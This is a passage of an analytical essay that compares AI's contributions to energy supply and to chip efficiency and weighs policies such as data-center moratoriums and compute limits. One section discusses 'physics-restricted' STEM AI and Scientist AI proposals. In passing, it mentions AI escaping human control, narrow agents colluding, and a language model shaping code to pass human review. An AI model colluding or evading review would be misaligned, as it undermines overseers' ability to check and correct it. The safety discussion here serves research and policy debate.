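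EPRI expects the largest training run of 2030 to draw more than 4 GW. A first fusion plant such as ARC, at 400 MW, would supply about a tenth of that, and Google's half of the output would supply about a twentieth. Adding 400 MW to 100 GW of AI data centers would increase computing power about as much as four days of chip progress at the recent rate. Matching a year of that progress would take 100 such plants.

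The conversion overstates the value of the energy gains because it assumes that power limits every site, while a better chip helps even where power isn't the limit. It also overstates the value of better chips, because the 40% efficiency gain reaches an existing data center only when its owner replaces the servers. Epoch AI found that leading chips stay in use for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years after their release. A new cooling controller could be running in the same building within months.

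### What AI has contributed to chips

A fair test compares what AI adds to the energy supply with what it adds to chip design. It would be unfair to compare AI's share of the energy gains with all progress in chips, because people made most of that progress, just as they built most of the power plants.

Google has the longest record. AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system trained by reinforcement learning, proposes where to place the blocks of circuits that make up a chip. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the system has produced more of the layout in each successive generation of TPUs, with shorter wires than the company's human designers achieved. Shorter wires save energy because a signal has less metal to charge. But wire length is only one influence on efficiency, and the published comparison doesn't give operations per joule.

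According to Google DeepMind (2026), AlphaEvolve, the code-improving program that the company has also mentioned for fusion, is now a regular tool in designing the next TPUs, and engineers have built one of its circuits into the silicon. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, calls the circuit counterintuitive but efficient. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data a cache should discard, work that had previously taken people months. Google doesn't report how much energy either result saves. A single circuit could save a great deal if the chip repeats it thousands of times, or almost nothing if it is rarely active.

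OpenAI has made larger claims. Maginative's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's models achieved "massive area reductions" in components that people had already optimized. Smaller components leave room for more circuits on the same silicon. But Brockman gave no percentage, and a smaller circuit doesn't always use less energy.

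OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, went from the start of design to a finished design ready for manufacturing in nine months. Tom's Hardware puts the usual time at 18 to 24 months. OpenAI's models sped up parts of the work, but it is unclear by how much. The company's partner Broadcom also saves time by reusing circuits from earlier chips.

Using AI to design chips faster could matter more than using it to improve any one circuit. If a company doubled efficiency with each two-year generation, and AI shortened the cycle to 21 months, the yearly efficiency gain would rise from 41% to 49%, and the advantage would compound. However, a design finished three months early may have to wait for the new manufacturing technology that a new generation also needs. It may also have to wait for fast memory, which Epoch AI names as perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025.

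Jalapeño is also for inference, not training, and its first use is planned for late 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). It could still help training indirectly. Suppose a 100 MW site uses 50 MW to serve users and 50 MW to train. A chip that does the same inference work with half the power would free 25 MW, enough to expand training by half, though the owner might well use it to serve more users instead.

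None of these companies has published an efficiency gain that outsiders can check, and none of the results comes from Nvidia, whose chips make up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. But AI's contribution to chips doesn't have to be large to exceed its contribution to energy. By 2030, machine learning might add about 2% more computing through cooling, 1% through grid software and 2% through load flexibility, for a total of 5%. All three figures are near the top of what the evidence supports. If chip efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would be 3.8 times as efficient after four years. To match the 5%, AI would have to account for just under 4% of that progress, or about 1.2% more operations per joule each year.

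Tools that lay out whole chips and redesign circuits seem capable of that, although this is unproven. If AI accounted for a tenth of the progress in chips, it would add about five months of progress by 2030, compared with less than two months for the energy gains combined. But little of this contribution would come from physics-restricted AI, because AlphaEvolve and OpenAI's models depend on large language models. AlphaChip, which works on the geometry of circuits, is closer to being physics-restricted.

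### The gains side by side

The gains in the table are relative to 100 GW of US AI data centers, except for cooling, where the gain applies to each site. The table shows the largest gain that seems plausible from all causes, then the part AI might account for.

| Source | Largest plausible gain | Once or compounding | Earliest date | Share owed to AI | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling control | 9% more computing (3 months of chip progress) | Once | Now | Uncertain, since classical optimization might do as well | High that the gain is no larger |
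| Grid: dynamic line rating | 10 GW (3–4 months) | Once, spread over years | Now on some lines, 10 GW by 2035 | A quarter, by assumption | Low |
| Load flexibility | 19 GW (6 months) | Once, and it may lapse when the grid catches up | Now in Texas, 2027 at PJM | A tenth, by assumption | Low |
| Fusion | 0.4 GW from the first plant (4 days) | Once per plant | Early 2030s, more likely late 2030s | Up to a year sooner | High that it is too late for 2030, low on the date |
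| Chip efficiency | 40% a year, or 3.8 times by late 2030 | Compounding | Now | Unpublished, perhaps a few percent to a tenth | High for the trend to 2030, low for AI's share |

Compounding accounts for most of the difference between the last row and the others. A new cooling controller improves a site once, and the next version can save only part of the energy that the first didn't. Chip designers, by contrast, start each generation from the efficiency of the previous one.

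The 10 GW for power lines would arrive by 2035, when AI data centers will probably draw far more than 100 GW, so it would then be worth less than three or four months of chip progress.

### Power times efficiency

Energy gains and better chips compound because the compute identity multiplies site power by operations per joule. A developer that doubles both does four times as much computing.

Extra energy and better chips therefore make each other more valuable. If machine learning brings ARC forward by six months, Google's share of the extra energy would support about 2 × 10^27 FLOP on today's chips. If the plant opens in 2033 and chips improve by 40% a year until then, the same energy would support about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, ten times as much. A company should therefore be willing to pay more for a megawatt as chips improve.

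But better chips also raise the output of every other megawatt, so the 200 MW plant's share of all AI computing would stay the same. That share determines how much the plant speeds up AI compared with a world without it. The larger number of operations is still a reason to expect strong demand for power in the 2030s.

A shortage of power makes efficiency more valuable. Vahdat writes that power, "not just chip supply," is a binding constraint in today's data centers, and gives this as the reason for optimizing efficiency from the chip to the building. Google sells access to these chips and benefits if customers care about efficiency, but its design choices are consistent with the statement. If companies respond to scarce electricity by working harder on efficient chips, an energy advance is worth less, because they would have made up part of the shortage without it.

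### When chips stop improving

Chips can't keep getting 40% more efficient every year forever. EPRI cites a 2023 study of the physical limits of today's kind of processor, which estimated that efficiency could still rise by a factor of 50 to 1,000, with a median of 200. At 40% a year, chips would reach the lowest of these limits around 2035, the median around 2039 and the highest around 2044. Progress would probably slow before it stopped, as it has slowed before. The efficiency of computers in general doubled every 1.6 years between 1950 and 2000, but has doubled only every 2.6 years since then.

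The other factors in the compute identity will reach their limits before chip efficiency does. Raising utilization from 35% to 100%, which no real training run could achieve, would equal about three years of chip progress. EPRI estimates that eliminating the power used by everything in the servers except the AI chips would equal two to three years. Improving PUE would add at most about a year. Once all of these gains, including those from chip efficiency, are used up and runs can't get longer, training compute can grow only as fast as the electricity supply. An energy advance that adds 5% to the supply would then add 5% to computing, and a few weeks of chip progress could no longer provide the same gain.

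If the first fusion plants open in the late 2030s and chips stop improving around 2040, fusion would become useful to AI just as electricity became the main source of growth in computing power. Fusion would still have to compete with solar power, gas and fission, which will have had another decade to get cheaper.

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the US economy and energy system to study the long run. Electricity use in the model is the amount of AI computing multiplied by the energy each operation needs. Income and prices determine how much computing people want. In the main case, a 1% rise in income raises demand for AI computing by 2.5%.

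If efficiency stays constant, AI data centers are projected to use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of US electricity. If efficiency doubles every 2.3 years until 2035, electricity demand rises sharply only after the improvement stops. If efficiency improves more slowly, by about 11% a year, rising incomes push demand up earlier. Varying people's sensitivity to the price of computing changes projected electricity use by no more than 5%, whereas a stronger response to income raises it by about 150% by mid-century.

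The model supports the point that energy matters more once efficiency stalls, but its numbers aren't a good guide to AI training. Under fast progress, it projected electricity demand so low that the team itself calls it implausible. Power for frontier training has more than doubled each year while chips improved at least that fast, because developers used better chips to train larger models. The model also leaves out local grid limits, so it can't show when a power shortage would hold back computing.

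Faster economic growth would make energy more important. Ostrovsky mentions modeling by Epoch AI in which AI transforms the economy, and demand for computing and power keeps rising well beyond 2030. In an extreme case, AI and robots would build most of the power plants, the chip factories and more robots. The energy supply would then compound, because each year's plants would help build the next year's. A fusion design that robots could copy quickly might be worth far more than the four days of chip progress in the table. But AI would already be very advanced in such an economy, so the energy supply would sustain AI progress more than start it.

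### What would reverse the ranking

In this comparison, AI contributes more through chips than through energy mainly because of the assumed rate of chip progress. If AI accounts for a tenth of the improvement in chips, its contribution by 2030 exceeds the 5% from energy as long as chips improve by more than about 13% a year. In 16-bit arithmetic, they have improved more slowly than that since 2022. If developers can't train well with fewer than 8 bits, and designers find no other savings, overall progress could slow to a similar rate within a few years. The next two generations of chips should show whether Nvidia can still improve efficiency after the last doubling from lower precision.

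The ranking also depends on how small AI's share of the energy gains is. If keeping a self-heating plasma stable required learned controllers, AI would deserve credit for most of fusion's output, although the plants would still arrive too late to matter before 2030. Load flexibility could affect the ranking sooner. If owners accepted power cuts because of learned scheduling, and half of the 19 GW depended on it, AI would add nearly 10% to computing power through flexibility alone. AI would then have to account for about 9% of the progress in chips, instead of 4%, for its chip gains to match its total energy gains.

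For a single company, energy gains can matter more than better chips today. Suppose a developer runs 1 GW of chips and has another 1 GW waiting for a grid connection. If it can connect the second site now by agreeing to cut its load on request, it doubles its computing, the same gain as two years of chip progress. More efficient chips would not help the second site until it had power. The industry as a whole gains much less, but a developer racing its competitors cares about when its own site is connected.

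## Whether an AI confined to physics stays clear of AI progress

The energy gains from machine learning look small compared with the gains from better chips, but some come from a kind of AI that a few safety researchers consider unusually safe. These researchers wanted to protect people from the AI itself, and wrote much less about what its inventions might do for other AI systems.

### What each restriction removes

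In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a design called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a powerful model only on abstract problems in those fields, and inspect its inner workings to check that it wasn't considering anything else. He mainly wanted to prevent deception. Modeling people, who pursue goals, might also make a system more likely to pursue goals of its own. Hubinger noted that a model that works only on permitted problems could still create another model that works on other problems.

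He drew on Kumar and Garrabrant, who list further dangers of modeling people. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer. Someone could also extort an AI that acts on human values by threatening those values. But Kumar and Garrabrant doubt that developers can keep all information about people out of an AI. A transit system exists to carry passengers, so its specification describes some of their needs, and even abstract puzzles reflect the interests of whoever chose them.

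In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) later proposed a "Scientist AI" with broad knowledge but no goals, whose only actions would be to report probabilities. They argue that an AI can escape human control only if it combines intelligence, goals and the ability to act. If asked whether an alloy would survive ten years in a fusion plant, the Scientist AI would weigh competing theories and give a probability. It would also learn about people, including how they lie, but it would treat a written claim as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as established fact.

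In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the idea further. Training would never reward an answer for its effects on the world, so nothing would push the system toward answers that steer events. They prove that this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, provided such predictors are rare to begin with and training behaves as they assume. They have specified what the system must do but haven't built it.

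Bengio and colleagues list designing even smarter AI more safely as one of the three main uses of Scientist AI. A STEM AI couldn't help with that, which Hubinger counted against it. Its inventions might make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any easier to build safely.

### Five systems against the definition

The definition of physics-restricted AI is easy to apply to some of the systems that work on energy and awkward to apply to others.

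| System | What it needs to know about machine learning | What it needs to know about people | Physics-restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller controller | Nothing | Nothing directly, though heat loads follow people's routines | Yes |
| Plasma controller | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| Line-rating forecaster | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| Scheduler of training jobs | How each job slows when it gets less power | How much delay customers accept | No |
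| Language model that writes control code | Nothing for the task, but its training text covers the subject | The same | No |

The plasma controller is the clearest case. It turns magnetic measurements into coil voltages and needs no information about why engineers chose a particular plasma shape. But it would not qualify as a Scientist AI, because it acts on the world thousands of times a second to reach a target. Bengio and colleagues would call it a narrow agent. They think narrow agents may be safe enough if their abilities are limited, although several such agents might collude.

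A line-rating forecaster needs only data about the weather and the lines. Grid operators use it together with demand forecasts, which depend on when people get home and cook dinner. Forecasting demand therefore takes only a very simple model of people, which doesn't help a system predict what an engineer will overlook in a safety review.

The chiller controller's data also contain some information about how companies train AI, because the heat load jumps when a training run starts. Today's small networks learn only that more heat is coming. A far more capable system might work out where the heat comes from, and its developers would then have trouble showing that it still met the definition of an AI confined to physics.

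The scheduler does not meet the definition because it predicts how machine-learning jobs behave. Yet it has no information about how to train a better model, and it is hardly more able to deceive anyone than the chiller controller. The definition therefore sorts systems by subject, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous they are.

A language model is not confined to physics, however narrow its task, but a control program it writes may be, since the program might contain only equations for pumps and fans. Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about independent audits would still apply to the program, because the language model that wrote it has learned what human reviewers tend to approve. To get the full benefit of the restriction, developers would also have to apply it to the tools that build the program.

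The definition also doesn't keep a system away from semiconductors, an omission that matters more for AI progress. An AI that designs a better transistor needs to understand electrons and materials, not machine learning, but it would speed up AI more directly than any power plant. To keep a physics-restricted AI clear of AI progress, its developers would have to exclude the physics of computer chips too.

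### A side effect the restriction doesn't cover

Suppose a STEM AI designs a fusion plant that costs half as much as a gas plant. Engineers check the design, a company builds it, and an AI developer buys the electricity to train a larger model. The STEM AI doesn't need a goal involving AI, or even a concept of AI, for this to happen. Its developers could inspect its inner workings perfectly and find nothing wrong, because the connection to AI depends entirely on other people's decisions.

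The restriction limits what the system knows but not who uses its results. Work on AI safety usually separates misalignment, in which a system pursues the wrong goals, from misuse, in which people do harm with it. The guarantees in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues cover only misalignment of the predictor itself, and the paper leaves misuse to other measures, such as security and the law. But selling electricity to a data center is a normal business deal, not misuse in any ordinary sense, so rules against misuse wouldn't prevent it.

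Bengio and colleagues also propose a guardrail in which a Scientist AI estimates the probability that releasing an answer would cause harm and withholds the answer if that probability is too high. A physics-restricted AI couldn't check its own work this way, since it has no information about the AI industry. A separate Scientist AI could, but it would probably approve almost everything, because one chiller setting or one new alloy adds very little to the risk from AI, even if thousands together add a good deal. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding partly independent controls around such a predictor. These would catch some of its mistakes, but they would also miss small contributions if they assessed one action at a time.

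### Turbines and solar panels

This argument seems too broad, because it also applies to ordinary power equipment. A gas engine has no goals and no model of people either, and more than 500 of them will power OpenAI's site in Shackelford County. On generous assumptions, machine learning might add the equivalent of about 5 GW to US AI data centers by 2030. Companies have already ordered 75 GW of equipment for private power plants. If helping to power AI training makes a physics-restricted AI unsafe, then turbine factories are about 15 times worse by that measure, and the same reasoning would also count against solar panels, transformers and concrete.

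A defender of the argument can answer that the concern is how large, fast and concentrated the counterfactual contribution is, and that the connection to AI training is harmless in itself. An ordinary gas engine contributes little by this standard, because a buyer who can't get one from one manufacturer can go to another, but there is no such substitute for a discovery that people would otherwise have made 20 years later.

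Speed matters because institutions need time to adjust. Solar power in Texas grew visibly over years. A power source that factories could copy within months would give regulators much less warning, although permits and construction would still slow it down.

The effect also depends on who gets the power. An extra 2 GW spread over 100 GW of AI data centers raises computing power by 2%. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so the same 2 GW would have doubled its capacity if it had received all of it and could have found the chips.

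This answer works, but it concedes most of the objection. Today's learned controllers make a small contribution, spread over many sites and years, so turbines deserve more attention than these controllers do. The argument is strong only for a much more capable system, one that could do decades of energy research in a short time. Hubinger had something like this in mind. He thought that a STEM AI's inventions might give its owner a decisive advantage, and he hoped the owner would use it to make other AI systems safe, but the owner could just as well use it to train them faster.

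The AI's restricted knowledge is also almost irrelevant under this answer, because a team of human physicists would raise the same concern if they made the same discovery at the same speed and sold it to the same company.

### Withholding results

A laboratory that made such a discovery could keep it secret. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail would automatically withhold answers it rated too risky, and no new law would be needed.

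If the laboratory belongs to an AI company, secrecy has the perverse effect of concentrating the gain. The company can still use a better cooling controller in its own data centers without publishing it, while its competitors go without. To avoid speeding up AI, the company would have to leave the controller unused, which few companies would do. Even then, other engineers would probably find a similar method before long.

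Withholding advances in cooling, power grids and fusion to slow down AI would deprive everyone else of large benefits. Hospitals and offices also run chillers, and a wind farm can connect sooner when the grid operator knows how much its lines can carry. A cheap fusion design could replace coal plants around the world. Withholding it would prolong their pollution, and other power sources might soon end the delay in AI progress. A short delay in publication seems easier to defend if the discovery is very large and governments need a few months to prepare.

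### Conditions on new power

Governments can instead publish the discovery and decide who gets the electricity. Some already set conditions for data centers, though for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Ireland requires new data centers to provide generating capacity. Singapore has offered at least 200 MW of data-center capacity through a competition that favors greener energy. Quebec's public utility distinguishes between kinds of computing by putting cryptocurrency mining in a separate rate category. A customer who connects for another purpose and is found mining within five years may face different charges.

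A similar rule could require large data centers to report whether they train frontier models, and to pass a safety audit before they get a bigger grid connection. Ordinary users would keep the benefit of cheaper power. But a utility can measure only how much electricity a site uses, so inspectors would need access to the company's records to check what the computers are doing.

Conditions on a particular power plant would achieve little. If a state reserved a new 400 MW fusion plant for households, those households would stop using 400 MW from older plants, and a data center could buy that power instead wherever transmission lines could carry it. To be effective, a condition would have to cover the data center's total supply, including its private generators. If it left those out, it would mostly encourage companies to leave the grid, as many are already doing.

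Several governments have gone further and paused new projects. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* reports that New York has paused state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more for up to a year. Maine's legislature approved a pause until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it because it didn't exempt a project with strong local support. KALW's *Bay Area cities extend or pass new moratoriums on data centers* (2026) reports that Oakland has extended its pause to October 2027 and that Fairfield has stopped accepting applications for 45 days. Such local pauses mainly move data centers elsewhere, which may be all the neighbors want but does little to slow AI.

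Other electricity users might not gain from a freeze either. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) argues that freezes and quotas make new power supply harder to finance. Lenders are more willing to fund a power plant that has a large customer, so a freeze might prevent some plants that would also have served households. But data centers compete with households for the existing supply, and capacity charges on PJM's grid recently rose by billions of dollars. Which effect is larger probably depends on how quickly developers can build plants in the region.

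### Limits on computing

A limit on computing would affect AI training directly and leave the new electricity for everyone else. Two bills in the US Congress take different approaches to such a limit. Heffernan (2026) describes their terms in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, though he strongly opposes both.

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers. It would cover sites above 20 MW with dense server racks or liquid cooling, and sites that develop or run AI at scale. The freeze would last until Congress passed laws on AI safety, electricity bills, union jobs and several other matters. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause all work on AI systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had issued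 safety rules. It would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

At 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP per megawatt over 100 days, a 20 MW site could perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, eleven times the threshold in the second bill. A site using less than 2 MW could reach that threshold in the same time. A rule based only on megawatts would therefore miss training runs that lawmakers worried about superintelligence would want to cover, and it would stop large sites that do no training.

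A fixed limit on operations weakens over time, because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. After two years, a run just under 10^25 FLOP could match one that previously took almost 9 × 10^25. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the limit, which would gradually cover smaller companies and universities.

A limit in one country may also push training abroad. The moratorium bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* objects that many of the bill's conditions have nothing to do with AI safety, and warns that long-lasting export controls encourage countries such as China to make their own chips. An international agreement would avoid some of these problems, but inspectors would need access to data centers in countries that distrust each other.

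Neither bill has had a hearing or a vote. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which improves the bills' chances, but President Trump supports the build-out and could veto them.

### Scarce power as a brake

Some people who worry about AI would rather leave electricity scarce. A gigawatt data center is hard to hide because it needs land, permits and a substation, and officials can often see one coming years ahead. A power shortage also slows developers without anyone having to agree on which AI systems are dangerous. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the general case that even limited or temporary restraint could help a great deal, but accepts that the trade-offs may count against particular measures. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* calls for both a freeze on data centers and a ban on superintelligence.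 The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* proposes a freeze that would last until public protections are in place.

Others share the worry but think a freeze is a poor response. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that a year without construction might delay frontier AI by only a few months, because existing data centers would keep running and developers would put more money into research. Past growth in training compute supports this estimate. Power accounted for about 55% of that growth, so if power stayed flat for a year while chips kept improving and training runs kept getting longer, developers would fall six or seven months behind. They would fall further behind if the freeze also stopped them from installing better chips.

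The same essay warns that a freeze wouldn't slow China and would tie AI safety to largely unrelated disputes about water and electricity. A commenter adds that progress might jump when the delayed computing power arrives. That could happen if developers used the pause to improve their methods or stockpile chips.

A general power shortage is an even worse way to slow AI than a freeze, because it slows the wrong people. The leading AI developers can afford to pay more or build their own power plants. A small manufacturer or a city that wants electric buses is more likely to give up, and most of the expected growth in US electricity demand comes from users like these, not data centers.

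The best argument for keeping electricity scarce is political. The essay's author, who opposes the moratorium, accepts that a delay of 6 to 12 months could leave important decisions to a later president who might handle them better. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) describes blocking data centers as a tempting shortcut and democratic oversight as the real task. A delay could be worthwhile if that oversight is a year or two away, but if nobody is preparing it, scarcity raises power prices for everyone and postpones the same decisions.
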